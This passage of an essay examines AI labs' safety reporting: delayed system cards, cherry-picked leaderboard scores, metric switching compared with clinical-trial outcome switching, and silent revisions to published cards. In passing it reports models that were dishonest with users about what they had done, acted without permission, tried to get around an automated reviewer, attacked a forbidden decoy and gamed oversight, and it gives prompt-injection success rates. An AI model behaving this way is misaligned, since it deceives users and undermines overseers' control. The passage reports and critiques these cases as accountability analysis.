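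Zou and colleagues also studied only drugs that won approval, and did not check whether companies reported side effects. Their figure of 100 percent is compatible with the Oxford group's figure of 40.9 percent reported on time, because the two studies covered very different trials. The FDA already had the results of every trial in the neuropsychiatric study, so a company that left results out of the registry would have been hiding them only from the public. No one outside an AI lab routinely holds a full set of its results.

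### AI models that launched without their safety documents

No registry lists AI models and the tests due for each, so there is no equivalent of the 4,209 trials. The recorded cases are only the launches where somebody noticed a gap, so they can't show what share of all launches have missing or late results.

| Model | First available | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card in mid-April, longer report in late June | Three weeks for the card, about three months for the longer report |
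| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card planned | – |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Card last updated August 20 | Between eight days and six weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | Card dated July 14 | Six days |

Google told Fortune on April 2, 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). If Google's statement was accurate, it had results while the public was already using the model, so its reporting was late.

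Google said the model was only a "preview". It promised a fuller technical report when the final version became generally available, and said it would publish such reports "once per model family". But Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that people could already use the preview through two Google products, and that Google was offering the model widely to US college students. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the first card "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had decided to hold back results until every user had the model. By July the Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages in the card, eight of them on the most serious risks.

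OpenAI gave a different reason for skipping a card, with a spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" in a TechCrunch story that AllSides (2025) excerpted. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. That explains why OpenAI thought it didn't need to publish a card, but not which safety tests it had run. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

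At the White House in July 2023, leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and others promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risks. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadlines. Google could therefore publish a model card three weeks late and call any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". The "state of the art" condition also gave OpenAI an argument for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1.

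xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and there was still none on July 17, 2025, when Nolan (2025) wrote *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which leaves open the possibility that an earlier version had appeared in between.

By a year later, SpaceX had taken over xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI. Grok 4.5 launched on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained that it came without safety documentation. That article comes from a minor trade site, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) supports it, because the card is dated July 14. The card has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, jailbreaks, child safety and self-harm. The six-day gap is clearly shorter than Grok 4's, though two launches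 are too few to establish a habit.

None of these four cases shows that a company delayed a document because of its contents. The products may have been ready before the reports were. OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the launch in early 2025. Yet it released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report in the same week that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1, so publishing on launch day is possible. Whatever the reason for the delays, people who chose Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks did so without Google's safety results.

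Outsiders often can't measure a delay from a company's own pages. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one date per card, usually that of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it shows June 27, 2025, so a reader would wrongly conclude that Google had published nothing for three months after the model's release. On November 23, 2026, the list had no entry for Gemini 4 Neon, released five days earlier, or for Gemini 4 Carbon, available to selected users since October. Google may have published those cards somewhere else, and without a deadline five days isn't obviously late. A company could make delays easy to check by showing each card's first publication date next to the latest one.

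### Test scores from models nobody saw

A lab can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The clearest evidence that companies do this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by a separate organization, LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

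In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena contests from January to March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Companies did not have to publish these versions' scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

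Picking the best of several scores inflates the result because each score includes some luck. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

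LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also said that the gap between the two identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that noise.

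The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as people keep voting. That estimate is plausible, because chance should move a score based on thousands of votes by about 5 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would then score about 11 points too high.

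Safety results pages usually have nothing like the new votes that correct a model's score on the Arena. Suppose a lab has ten versions of a model, each of which would truly pass 90 percent of a safety test, and chance moves each result by about 2 points. If the lab releases the version with the best result, that result will average about 93 percent. It will stay on the page because the lab has no reason to run the test again. The lab could avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose the version and publishing that version's score on another set.

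Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions a company could test at once. LMArena instead planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The label would warn readers that the score was noisy, but they still wouldn't see the scores of the company's other versions. An independently run leaderboard can therefore still omit results if its operator lets companies choose which of their models appear.

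Developers have a fair case for keeping some results private. They produce many experimental versions, most of which nobody will ever use, and publishing scores for all the discarded ones could confuse readers more than it helps them. Publishing the number of versions tested and the range of their scores would solve most of the selection problem without identifying any of them.

### When the clock should start

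A deadline for reporting a model's safety results could run from any of several events. A laboratory tests the model repeatedly over months while it is still changing, lets its own staff use it, offers it to a few partners, sells it to the public and then updates it. A trial has a clearer end because it has a last participant and a last measurement.

The date of a public launch is the easiest to establish. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a set timeline, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Under the lawmakers' definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as deployed even while Google called it a preview, because the public could use it.

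A public launch can have several dates. SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 card six days after software developers could first pay for the model. By then every user of the coding tool Cursor also had it, but SpaceXAI had not yet added it to its consumer apps. A card's delay should be measured from the day the first group can get the model just by signing up or paying, because those people are already relying on it.

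A limited preview is a harder case. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do. It launched the model publicly on July 9, 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A public report due on the first day of the preview would have been due before those assessments were done. But if no report were due until the public launch, a company could extend a preview for months and add thousands of customers without publishing one. Limiting how long a preview can last, or how many people can take part, would prevent that without hindering a short round of testing.

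A reporting deadline that runs from a model's launch never applies to a model that the company cancels. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The public heard this because OpenAI's head of safety systems gave an interview. A launch-based rule would not have required OpenAI to publish the results, although they could help other laboratories and show how well OpenAI's training methods were working. Under FDAAA, by contrast, a drug company has to report a covered trial even if it gives up on the drug.

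A reporting deadline that runs from the end of a test, as FDAAA's does, would cover canceled models, but it would also cover a huge number of routine tests on half-finished ones, and only the lab would know the dates. A deadline that runs from the start of internal use has the same problem, since outsiders can't see when employees start working with a model, and announcing it would tell competitors what was coming. Reporting on a regular schedule avoids both problems. Anthropic, for example, has committed to regular Risk Reports, and its August 2026 report discussed an unreleased model under the name "Model 2", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Under Anthropic's schedule, a result may wait up to six months, but its publication doesn't depend on a launch.

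A company can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or without telling anyone. Updates can be so frequent that writing a full system card for each small one would take a lot of work and add little information. The company could instead rerun a short, fixed set of safety tests every month on whatever version its customers are using, and publish the scores with the version number. Readers would then have a current result even if they didn't know the model had been updated.

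The length of the deadline matters as much as the event that starts it. A year is reasonable for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades, but OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and was replacing the model by August. With a one-year deadline, a laboratory could publish safety results on time for a model it no longer offered. On the day of a public launch, the laboratory should publish the results it used in deciding to release the model, since it must already have them. It could have a few weeks to publish results from tests that finish later.

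## Switching metrics between updates

A lab can publish on time, leave no gaps and still mislead readers by changing what it measures. Metric switching means replacing, adding or redefining a published metric after the results are known, without declaring the change. A declared change isn't switching, even when the reason for it is poor, because readers can judge the reason for themselves.

Metric switching can take several forms:

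- **Dropping:** the laboratory stops publishing a metric that got worse.
- **Adding:** it starts publishing a metric because the new model does well on it.
- **Promoting:** it moves a good result from an appendix to the summary, or a bad one the other way.
- **Redefining:** it keeps a metric's name but changes the prompts, the grader or the rule for what counts as a failure.
- **Changing the time point or setting:** a medical researcher reports pain after three months instead of the planned six, or a laboratory reports jailbreaks after five attempts instead of 50.

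### How choosing afterwards produces good news

Suppose a lab tracks 12 safety metrics and releases an update that doesn't change how safe its model is. The scores still move by chance, so each metric has an even chance of rising. Assume for now that the metrics move independently. If the lab names four metrics before testing, the probability that all four rise is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent.

If the laboratory chooses which four metrics to publish after seeing the results, it only needs any four of the 12 to have risen. There are 4,096 equally likely patterns of rises and falls, and 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of them have three rises or fewer. The laboratory can therefore publish four improvements 93 percent of the time without misreporting any number.

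Real metrics are correlated. A model that refuses more requests will probably score better on violence, hate and self-harm. This correlation makes four metrics chosen in advance more likely to all rise, and makes the lab less likely to find four improved metrics after a bad run.

| Correlation between metrics | Four chosen in advance all rise | At least four of the 12 rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 93% |
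| 0.5 | 20% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The middle row assumes the changes follow a bell curve, so every count of rising metrics from 0 to 12 is equally likely, and nine of those 13 counts are four or more. If the metrics are perfectly correlated, the publisher gains nothing by choosing among them after seeing the results. A page with varied tests, from gore to hacking to political bias, probably has lower correlations than a narrow one, so its publisher has more room to choose.

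### How often medical researchers switch outcomes

In medical research, a trial's outcomes are the things it measures. Researchers base their main conclusion on one or a few primary outcomes, add a longer list of secondary ones, and are supposed to register both before the trial starts. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had compared registered outcomes with published ones. The median study found a discrepancy in a primary outcome in 31 percent of its trials. Among studies that used only outcomes registered in advance, the median was 41 percent.

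The share of trials with discrepancies ranged from 0 to 100 percent across individual studies, so 31 percent is a rough guide. Some of the studies, covering 1,288 trials, broke the discrepancies down by type. Researchers most often added a new primary outcome, in 13 percent of trials. They left out a registered primary outcome in 9 percent, changed the time of measurement in 8 percent, demoted a primary outcome to secondary in 7 percent and promoted a secondary outcome to primary in 5 percent.

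Switching metrics could be just carelessness if it favored no particular result. Eight of the studies checked whether it did, and in the median study, half of the assessable changes favored a statistically significant result. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that 130 of 389 trials had changed a primary outcome, and that those trials reported effects about 16 percent larger than the others. The gap is what one would expect if some researchers chose outcomes that had turned out well, though trials that change outcomes may also differ in other ways.

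Anyone who checks only the current registry entry will miss some switches. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) covers 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 41 of them, researchers had edited the registered primary outcome after the study began, and the latest entry matched the published paper.

### COMPare

These studies counted switches long after the papers had appeared. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct switches within weeks of publication. They examined every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which researchers should report every planned outcome and explain any change they made after the trial started.

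For each trial, the team looked for a full protocol dated before the trial began or, failing that, the registry entry as it stood then. One researcher searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome and noted any new outcome that the authors had not flagged as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

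The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the change was disclosed in the paper, and did not judge the reason for it.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
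| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The figures for single journals are less reliable than the totals. The BMJ's 25 percent, for example, is one primary outcome out of four. Across all the journals, authors declared only 14 percent of the outcomes they had added, and 58 of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy that called for a letter. Journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and formally corrected the reported outcomes of only one trial.

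The study shows that registering a plan has little effect on published papers if nobody compares the two before publication. It did not test whether the authors switched outcomes to get better results.

### The journals' objections

The editors of Annals argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", and that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome, and so accepted any declared change. Readers need to know about a change because a significant result means less if the researchers could choose among several outcomes.

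A vague plan can leave researchers free to choose a metric after seeing the results. In one trial published in Annals of Internal Medicine, the researchers had registered "glycaemic control" (control of blood sugar) as a primary outcome without saying how they would measure it. *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?* (Goldacre, 2016) points out that they reported fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance as primary outcomes, and both showed significant effects. They reported HbA1c, a standard measure of long-term blood sugar, as a secondary outcome, and it showed no significant effect. The editors replied that the researchers had just defined the term differently. The record doesn't show whether the researchers chose their definition before or after seeing the results.

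Annals also objected that registry entries are often outdated or vague, and said that it relied mainly on protocols. But none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders couldn't repeat its checks. The journal changed its rules in April 2016 and now requires authors to publish the original protocol and any changes to it, according to Lewis in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*. Annals told reporters that it had planned the change before COMPare's complaints.

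The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA said they lacked space to print every planned outcome. That is hard to accept when authors were adding more than five unplanned outcomes per paper. The New England Journal also said it had never required authors to follow CONSORT and that readers could compare the documents themselves, but this takes several hours per paper, and few readers will do it.

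The New England Journal also disputed COMPare's coding. It gave reporters a list of six supposed mistakes in the assessment of a hepatitis C trial, but Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, they wrote, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. COMPare admitted two errors among 756 discrepancies. It was judging its own work, but it had posted every coding sheet online, where authors and editors with a motive to find mistakes could look for them.

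In a second 2019 paper under the *COMPare* title, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analyzed replies from 20 research teams. One team complained that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, so two questionnaires on depression and anxiety gave its trial 21 undeclared outcomes. This rule does inflate the average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial, but it matters less for the finding that 13 of the 67 trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether.

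Another team had changed its analysis plan after the trial began, but said it finalized the plan before anyone could see which patients had received which treatment. If so, the results couldn't have guided its choices. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT still requires authors to declare such changes. Both points are fair, since finalizing the plan that early guards against bias and declaring the changes lets readers check for it. An AI lab would have more trouble using the team's defense, because it tests a model repeatedly during development and may already know roughly how the model will score.

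Eight of the 58 teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three others said their mistake was not updating the registry to match the paper, a change that would have removed the evidence of the discrepancy.

### Applying the same test to OpenAI

Safety results pages have no registered plan, so an outsider has to compare each document with the previous one. This is a weaker check than COMPare's because it can't detect choices the laboratory made before it first published a metric. In the table below, a change counts as declared if OpenAI mentioned it at the time. The last column contains an assessment of the reasons for each change, which COMPare did not attempt, based only on evidence that OpenAI published.

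| Date | Change | Declared? | Does the evidence support the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Plan announced to stop publishing the Standard test of forbidden content and report the harder Production Benchmarks instead | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026 | Attackers who adapt over several turns replace StrongReject | Yes | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | Two tests of monitorability dropped | Yes | Partly |
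| April 2026 | Two image tests removed | Yes | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Health scores adjusted for length | Yes | Yes |
| May 2026 | Hate and harassment tests merged | Yes | Plausible, but no figures |
| May to August 2026 | New scores for the same models | Only by a general warning | No specific reason given |
| September 2026 | Connectors test retired | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 | Search and Function-Calling test retired | Yes | No |
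| September 2026 | "Safe completion rate" replaces "not_unsafe" | Not alongside the scores | No reason given there |

OpenAI handled the first of these changes well. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explained that recent models scored almost perfectly on the Standard test, said that OpenAI would soon stop publishing those scores, and gave results for the old and new tests side by side. The new test was also less flattering, so a lab looking for better scores would not have switched to it. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models did worse on it than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in several areas, and the declines on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content were statistically significant.

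OpenAI's change to its health scores shows why the timing of a metric change matters. HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI began taking points off answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. It also recalculated older models' scores and published the adjusted and unadjusted figures together.

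Two months later, whether the next model had improved depended on the metric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol an adjusted score of 57.0, up from 56.5 for GPT-5.5, but the unadjusted score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. Readers don't have good reason to suspect metric switching, because OpenAI had introduced the adjustment one model earlier and still printed both figures. They would have had good reason if the adjustment had first appeared with GPT-5.6.

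### New names and moving scores

Until August 2026, OpenAI's main metric for forbidden content was not_unsafe, which checked a model's output. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls the main metric "safe completion rate" and defines it as checking the model's "response and actions". OpenAI does not mention the old name there or say whether the calculation changed. The word "actions" suggests the new metric may be broader, since Astra can operate other software. In the tests with simulated users, the name changed from not_unsafe to "safe", but the definition stayed the same.

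The new name is probably harmless, and OpenAI also published scores for older models under it, so readers can still compare Astra with Sol. But OpenAI could have said in one sentence whether the evaluation had also changed, as it did in May when it renamed its "violence" category "gore" and called this "a naming change, not a change in the underlying evaluation".

A metric can also keep its name while the test behind it changes. The GPT-5.5 Instant scores that changed between the May and August cards were part of a wider pattern.

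| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.839 |

Both models moved in the same direction on all five tests, probably because the tests changed more than the models did. In the April card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. If OpenAI later stopped counting these translations as failures, every model's hate score would have risen. That would be a sensible correction, but OpenAI did not say in August that it had made one.

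Instead, OpenAI repeated its general warning against comparing scores across cards, saying that policies, graders and datasets "evolve over time". The warning is honest, and rescoring older models in each table is the right way to keep comparisons within a card fair. But a lab could use the same warning to cover any change. COMPare would not have accepted a paper that said only that outcomes sometimes change, because authors had to report which ones had changed.

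Medical trials also sometimes have mismatched numbers in different reports. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry and journal results for 94 large trials. Only one had different primary outcomes in the two places, but 19 had different results for the same outcome. An auditor who compared only the names of the metrics would have missed those 19.

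### Retiring tests that models pass or fail

In September 2026, OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests as saturated, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". Connectors was clearly saturated, since all three GPT-5.6 models had scored at least 0.999 on it in June.

The published scores for the other test, Search and Function-Calling, don't support the claim. In June, Sol scored 0.910, the mid-priced Terra 0.946 and the smaller Luna 0.897, so attackers still succeeded roughly 5 to 10 percent of the time. In August, OpenAI described both tests but gave scores only for Connectors. Astra may well have scored close to 1.000 on Search and Function-Calling, which would justify retiring that test, but OpenAI didn't include the score when it announced the decision.

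OpenAI's replacement test uses attacks from GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that attacks hidden in material Sol read succeeded 3.77 percent of the time. The rate for Astra was 0.21 percent. OpenAI retired the earlier test because it was saturated, but on published figures the replacement is closer to saturation.

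OpenAI had a better reason available for switching metrics. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) disclosed that the company's prompt injection tests at the time came from the same data it used for training, so they could not show how a model would handle new attacks. OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test Astra, and the results were much less flattering. Attackers who could make 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, down from 27.0 percent for Sol. A company trying to hide weakness to prompt injection would be unlikely to add that figure.

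The two monitorability tests are a harder case, because OpenAI dropped them after a bad result. GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking's in two groups of tests, and the company traced the declines to tests called Anti-Scheming and Memory. Its staff read samples and concluded that much of the decline probably came from faulty grading. In Anti-Scheming, for example, the monitor flagged generally suspicious behavior while the grader looked for one specific kind. OpenAI announced it would drop both tests until it had better versions.

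OpenAI disclosed the change, explained it in detail and admitted that it could not fully rule out other causes for the Memory result. But it looked for faults in tests on which the model had done badly and describes no similar check of the "impossible tasks" setting, where the model had become easier to monitor, even though grading errors can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI could have kept publishing results from the flawed tests, with a caveat, until the new versions were ready. A continuous record would have been useful to readers in September, when the company reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol.

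OpenAI said it removed the two image tests, which covered illicit requests and attack planning, because its tests of forbidden content already measured those harms. That is a good reason only if the forbidden content tests include images, and OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention any.

### Disordered eating on Anthropic's hub

Anthropic has published a short series of results on disordered eating. When it reported the small decline from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, it kept the same metric, setting and comparison with the previous model, so by COMPare's standard nothing needs correcting.

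But the series stops there, because the hub's entries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cover other topics. Anthropic tells readers that the hub is a selection, but a company that picks different topics for each model can choose them after seeing the scores, as in the example with 12 metrics. Anthropic's selection includes declines, which is some evidence against deliberate cherry-picking. A fixed list of topics for every model would be better evidence and would let readers follow each topic from one model to the next.

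### When a saturated test can still catch a decline

A saturated test can still show that a new model is worse than the last one, though not that it is better. It may even detect a decline better than a hard test would. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the old model fails two while the new one fails 10. If both models were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. On a test where the old model fails 300 prompts, eight more failures would look like ordinary noise.

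A lab that retires a safety test after its models get perfect scores could miss lower scores from later models. On OpenAI's extremism test, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking all scored a perfect 1.000, but GPT-5.5 then scored 0.925. None of the six models or versions in the August 2026 table got a perfect score either, although the test may have changed by then.

The extremism test also seems to be small. The scores OpenAI has published for it are all consistent with a set of 53 conversations, which would make 0.925 equal to four failures. The difference between four failures and none could be due to chance. But a perfect score on 53 conversations is also weak evidence, because a model that failed 5 percent of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 15 tries. Some tests may look saturated only because they have too few prompts to catch rare failures.

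Labs have good reasons to remove some old tests from the page. Rows of near-perfect scores can make a model look safer than it is and distract readers from the harder tests. Old prompts also go out of date, and if they are in the training data, a model may pass them without being any safer.

A laboratory could avoid both problems by removing a saturated test from its main tables but still running it on each new model. It would set a minimum score when it retires the test. It would then publish each new result in an appendix, with a prominent notice if a model scores below the minimum. Existing automated tests cost little to rerun. OpenAI already does some of this. It still publishes the older versions of HealthBench "for completeness", though it believes the original is nearly saturated, and it checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. If it did the same for Search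 and Function-Calling, readers could see whether Astra had saturated the test and whether later models stayed at that level.

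## Changing a page after it is published

Readers can catch a switched metric by comparing a new document with an older one, but only if the older one has not changed since it was published. A laboratory can edit its web pages at any time, so a claim that a customer or journalist relied on last week may no longer be there to check. A silent revision is a change the laboratory makes to a published result or its description without a dated notice.

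Four kinds of change matter here, along with the failure to make any:

- Correction replaces a number or statement that was wrong. To judge it, readers need the old value, the new value and the cause of the error.
- Rescoring gives a model a new score for a test it has already taken. Readers need to know whether the model, the prompts or the grader changed.
- Rewording changes what the laboratory claims about the same results, so readers need the old wording.
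- Removal takes something off the page. Readers need a note of what it was, and preferably a copy.
- Neglect leaves the page alone while the models change. Readers need to know when someone last checked it.

### The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and by the end of the month had listed six revisions at the top of the page. Two only added appendices, one on the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and one on an agent product called dots. The other four affected results or claims already published.

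On September 22, OpenAI changed Astra's HealthBench scores, which had been on the page for 19 days, "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". It did not publish the old scores next to the new ones or explain what had been misconfigured.

A reader can probably recover one of the original scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra 63.4 percent on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions, while the corrected card gives 64.7. Both documents give GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5, so they seem to use the same measure. If 63.4 was also the card's original figure, the correction increased Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. The announcement has no scores for the other three versions of HealthBench, so a reader can't use it to recover those.

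The correction may be right, but it appears to have helped OpenAI, so it matters whether the company checks its good scores as carefully as its bad ones. Readers could judge this better if they knew how OpenAI found the error. The lengths of the earlier answers would also be useful, because OpenAI adjusts these scores for length. The corrected answers average 3,185 characters. If the earlier ones were much longer or shorter, the fault probably affected how Astra wrote, not just how the grader scored it.

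OpenAI did better with its alignment tests, which measure whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. On the same day, it reported "slightly updated versions" of five of these tests in the appendix, with new scores for Astra, and left the original results in the main text. Readers can therefore see how the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, differ between the two versions.

| What GPT-5.6 Sol did | Main text | Appendix | Test updated? |
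|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked its action | 5% | 7.3% | Yes |
| Attacked a forbidden decoy during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 59.6% | Yes |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 52% | No |

Sol did worse on both updated tests, and its score on the test OpenAI didn't update stayed the same. Astra had no failures on the first two tests in either version, so the updates don't weaken OpenAI's claim that Astra behaved better than Sol. But OpenAI did not describe the updates, and part of the difference on the decoy test may come from a change in what OpenAI counted. The main text refers to a "substantial attack" and the appendix to any attempt. OpenAI gave a third figure, 48.2 percent, for Sol on what appears to be the same test in the launch announcement.

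A reader who mixed the two versions could easily misjudge how Luna compares with Sol. On the updated reviewer test, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna tried to get around the block 4.3 percent of the time. That looks clearly better than Sol's updated rate of 7.3 percent, but about the same as Sol's original 5 percent.

The two revisions of September 9 mostly changed wording. In one, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also identified which tests it had built after Astra's training finished. These changes made the card more useful, though less flattering. But OpenAI did not mark the new sentences, so later readers can't tell how strongly it worded its claims during the first six days, when press coverage was probably heaviest.

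In the other revision, OpenAI removed the chart from its section on models' reasoning about their graders. It also added examples of such reasoning and explained that "oversight gaming" was its new name for what the previous card had called "undermining evaluation validity", which lets readers follow the subject from one card to the next. The section still contains unfavorable findings, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed the chart to hide the topic. But readers can't tell from the current page whether the removed chart showed anything that the remaining charts don't.

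The log therefore shows readers the date, the subject and usually the reason for each change, but they can't use it to reconstruct the card as it stood on September 3. OpenAI could solve this by keeping a copy of every version at its own permanent URL.

### What an old value is worth

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and the card's change log includes some of the old wording. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend) from "low" to "very low", the rating already given in the detailed section.

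That small correction mattered two months later. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low, citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Someone who had saved the original June summary would have seen "low" both times and concluded that nothing had changed, but the log shows that the rating went up.

An unusual correction in the same log concerns the grading of a computer-aided design test. Anthropic had described a change to the grading, then found that it had not yet made that change when it produced the published scores. The scores stayed the same, but readers had been wrong about what they measured. Other entries are less informative, such as one that mentions only "a minor error" in the description of a chart.

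Anthropic also rewrote parts of the card because it had replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards within days of launch. The original description was out of date, though not mistaken. Anthropic kept its discussion of the concerns that the first safeguard had raised and noted which version the discussion was about. If a lab overwrote such a passage, the page would be accurate, but people who had used the model in its first days could no longer look up how it had worked then.

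### Why rescored models break a time series

Readers can tell whether models are getting safer only if scores are comparable over time. A score, S(m, g, d), depends on at least the model version (m), the grader (g) and the prompt data (d).

Suppose a laboratory publishes a score for model A in May and one for its successor, B, in August. In between, it has updated A, the grader and the prompts. There are now three published scores:

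- S(A₁, g₁, d₁), the May score for A
- S(A₂, g₂, d₂), the August score for the updated A
- S(B, g₂, d₂), the August score for B

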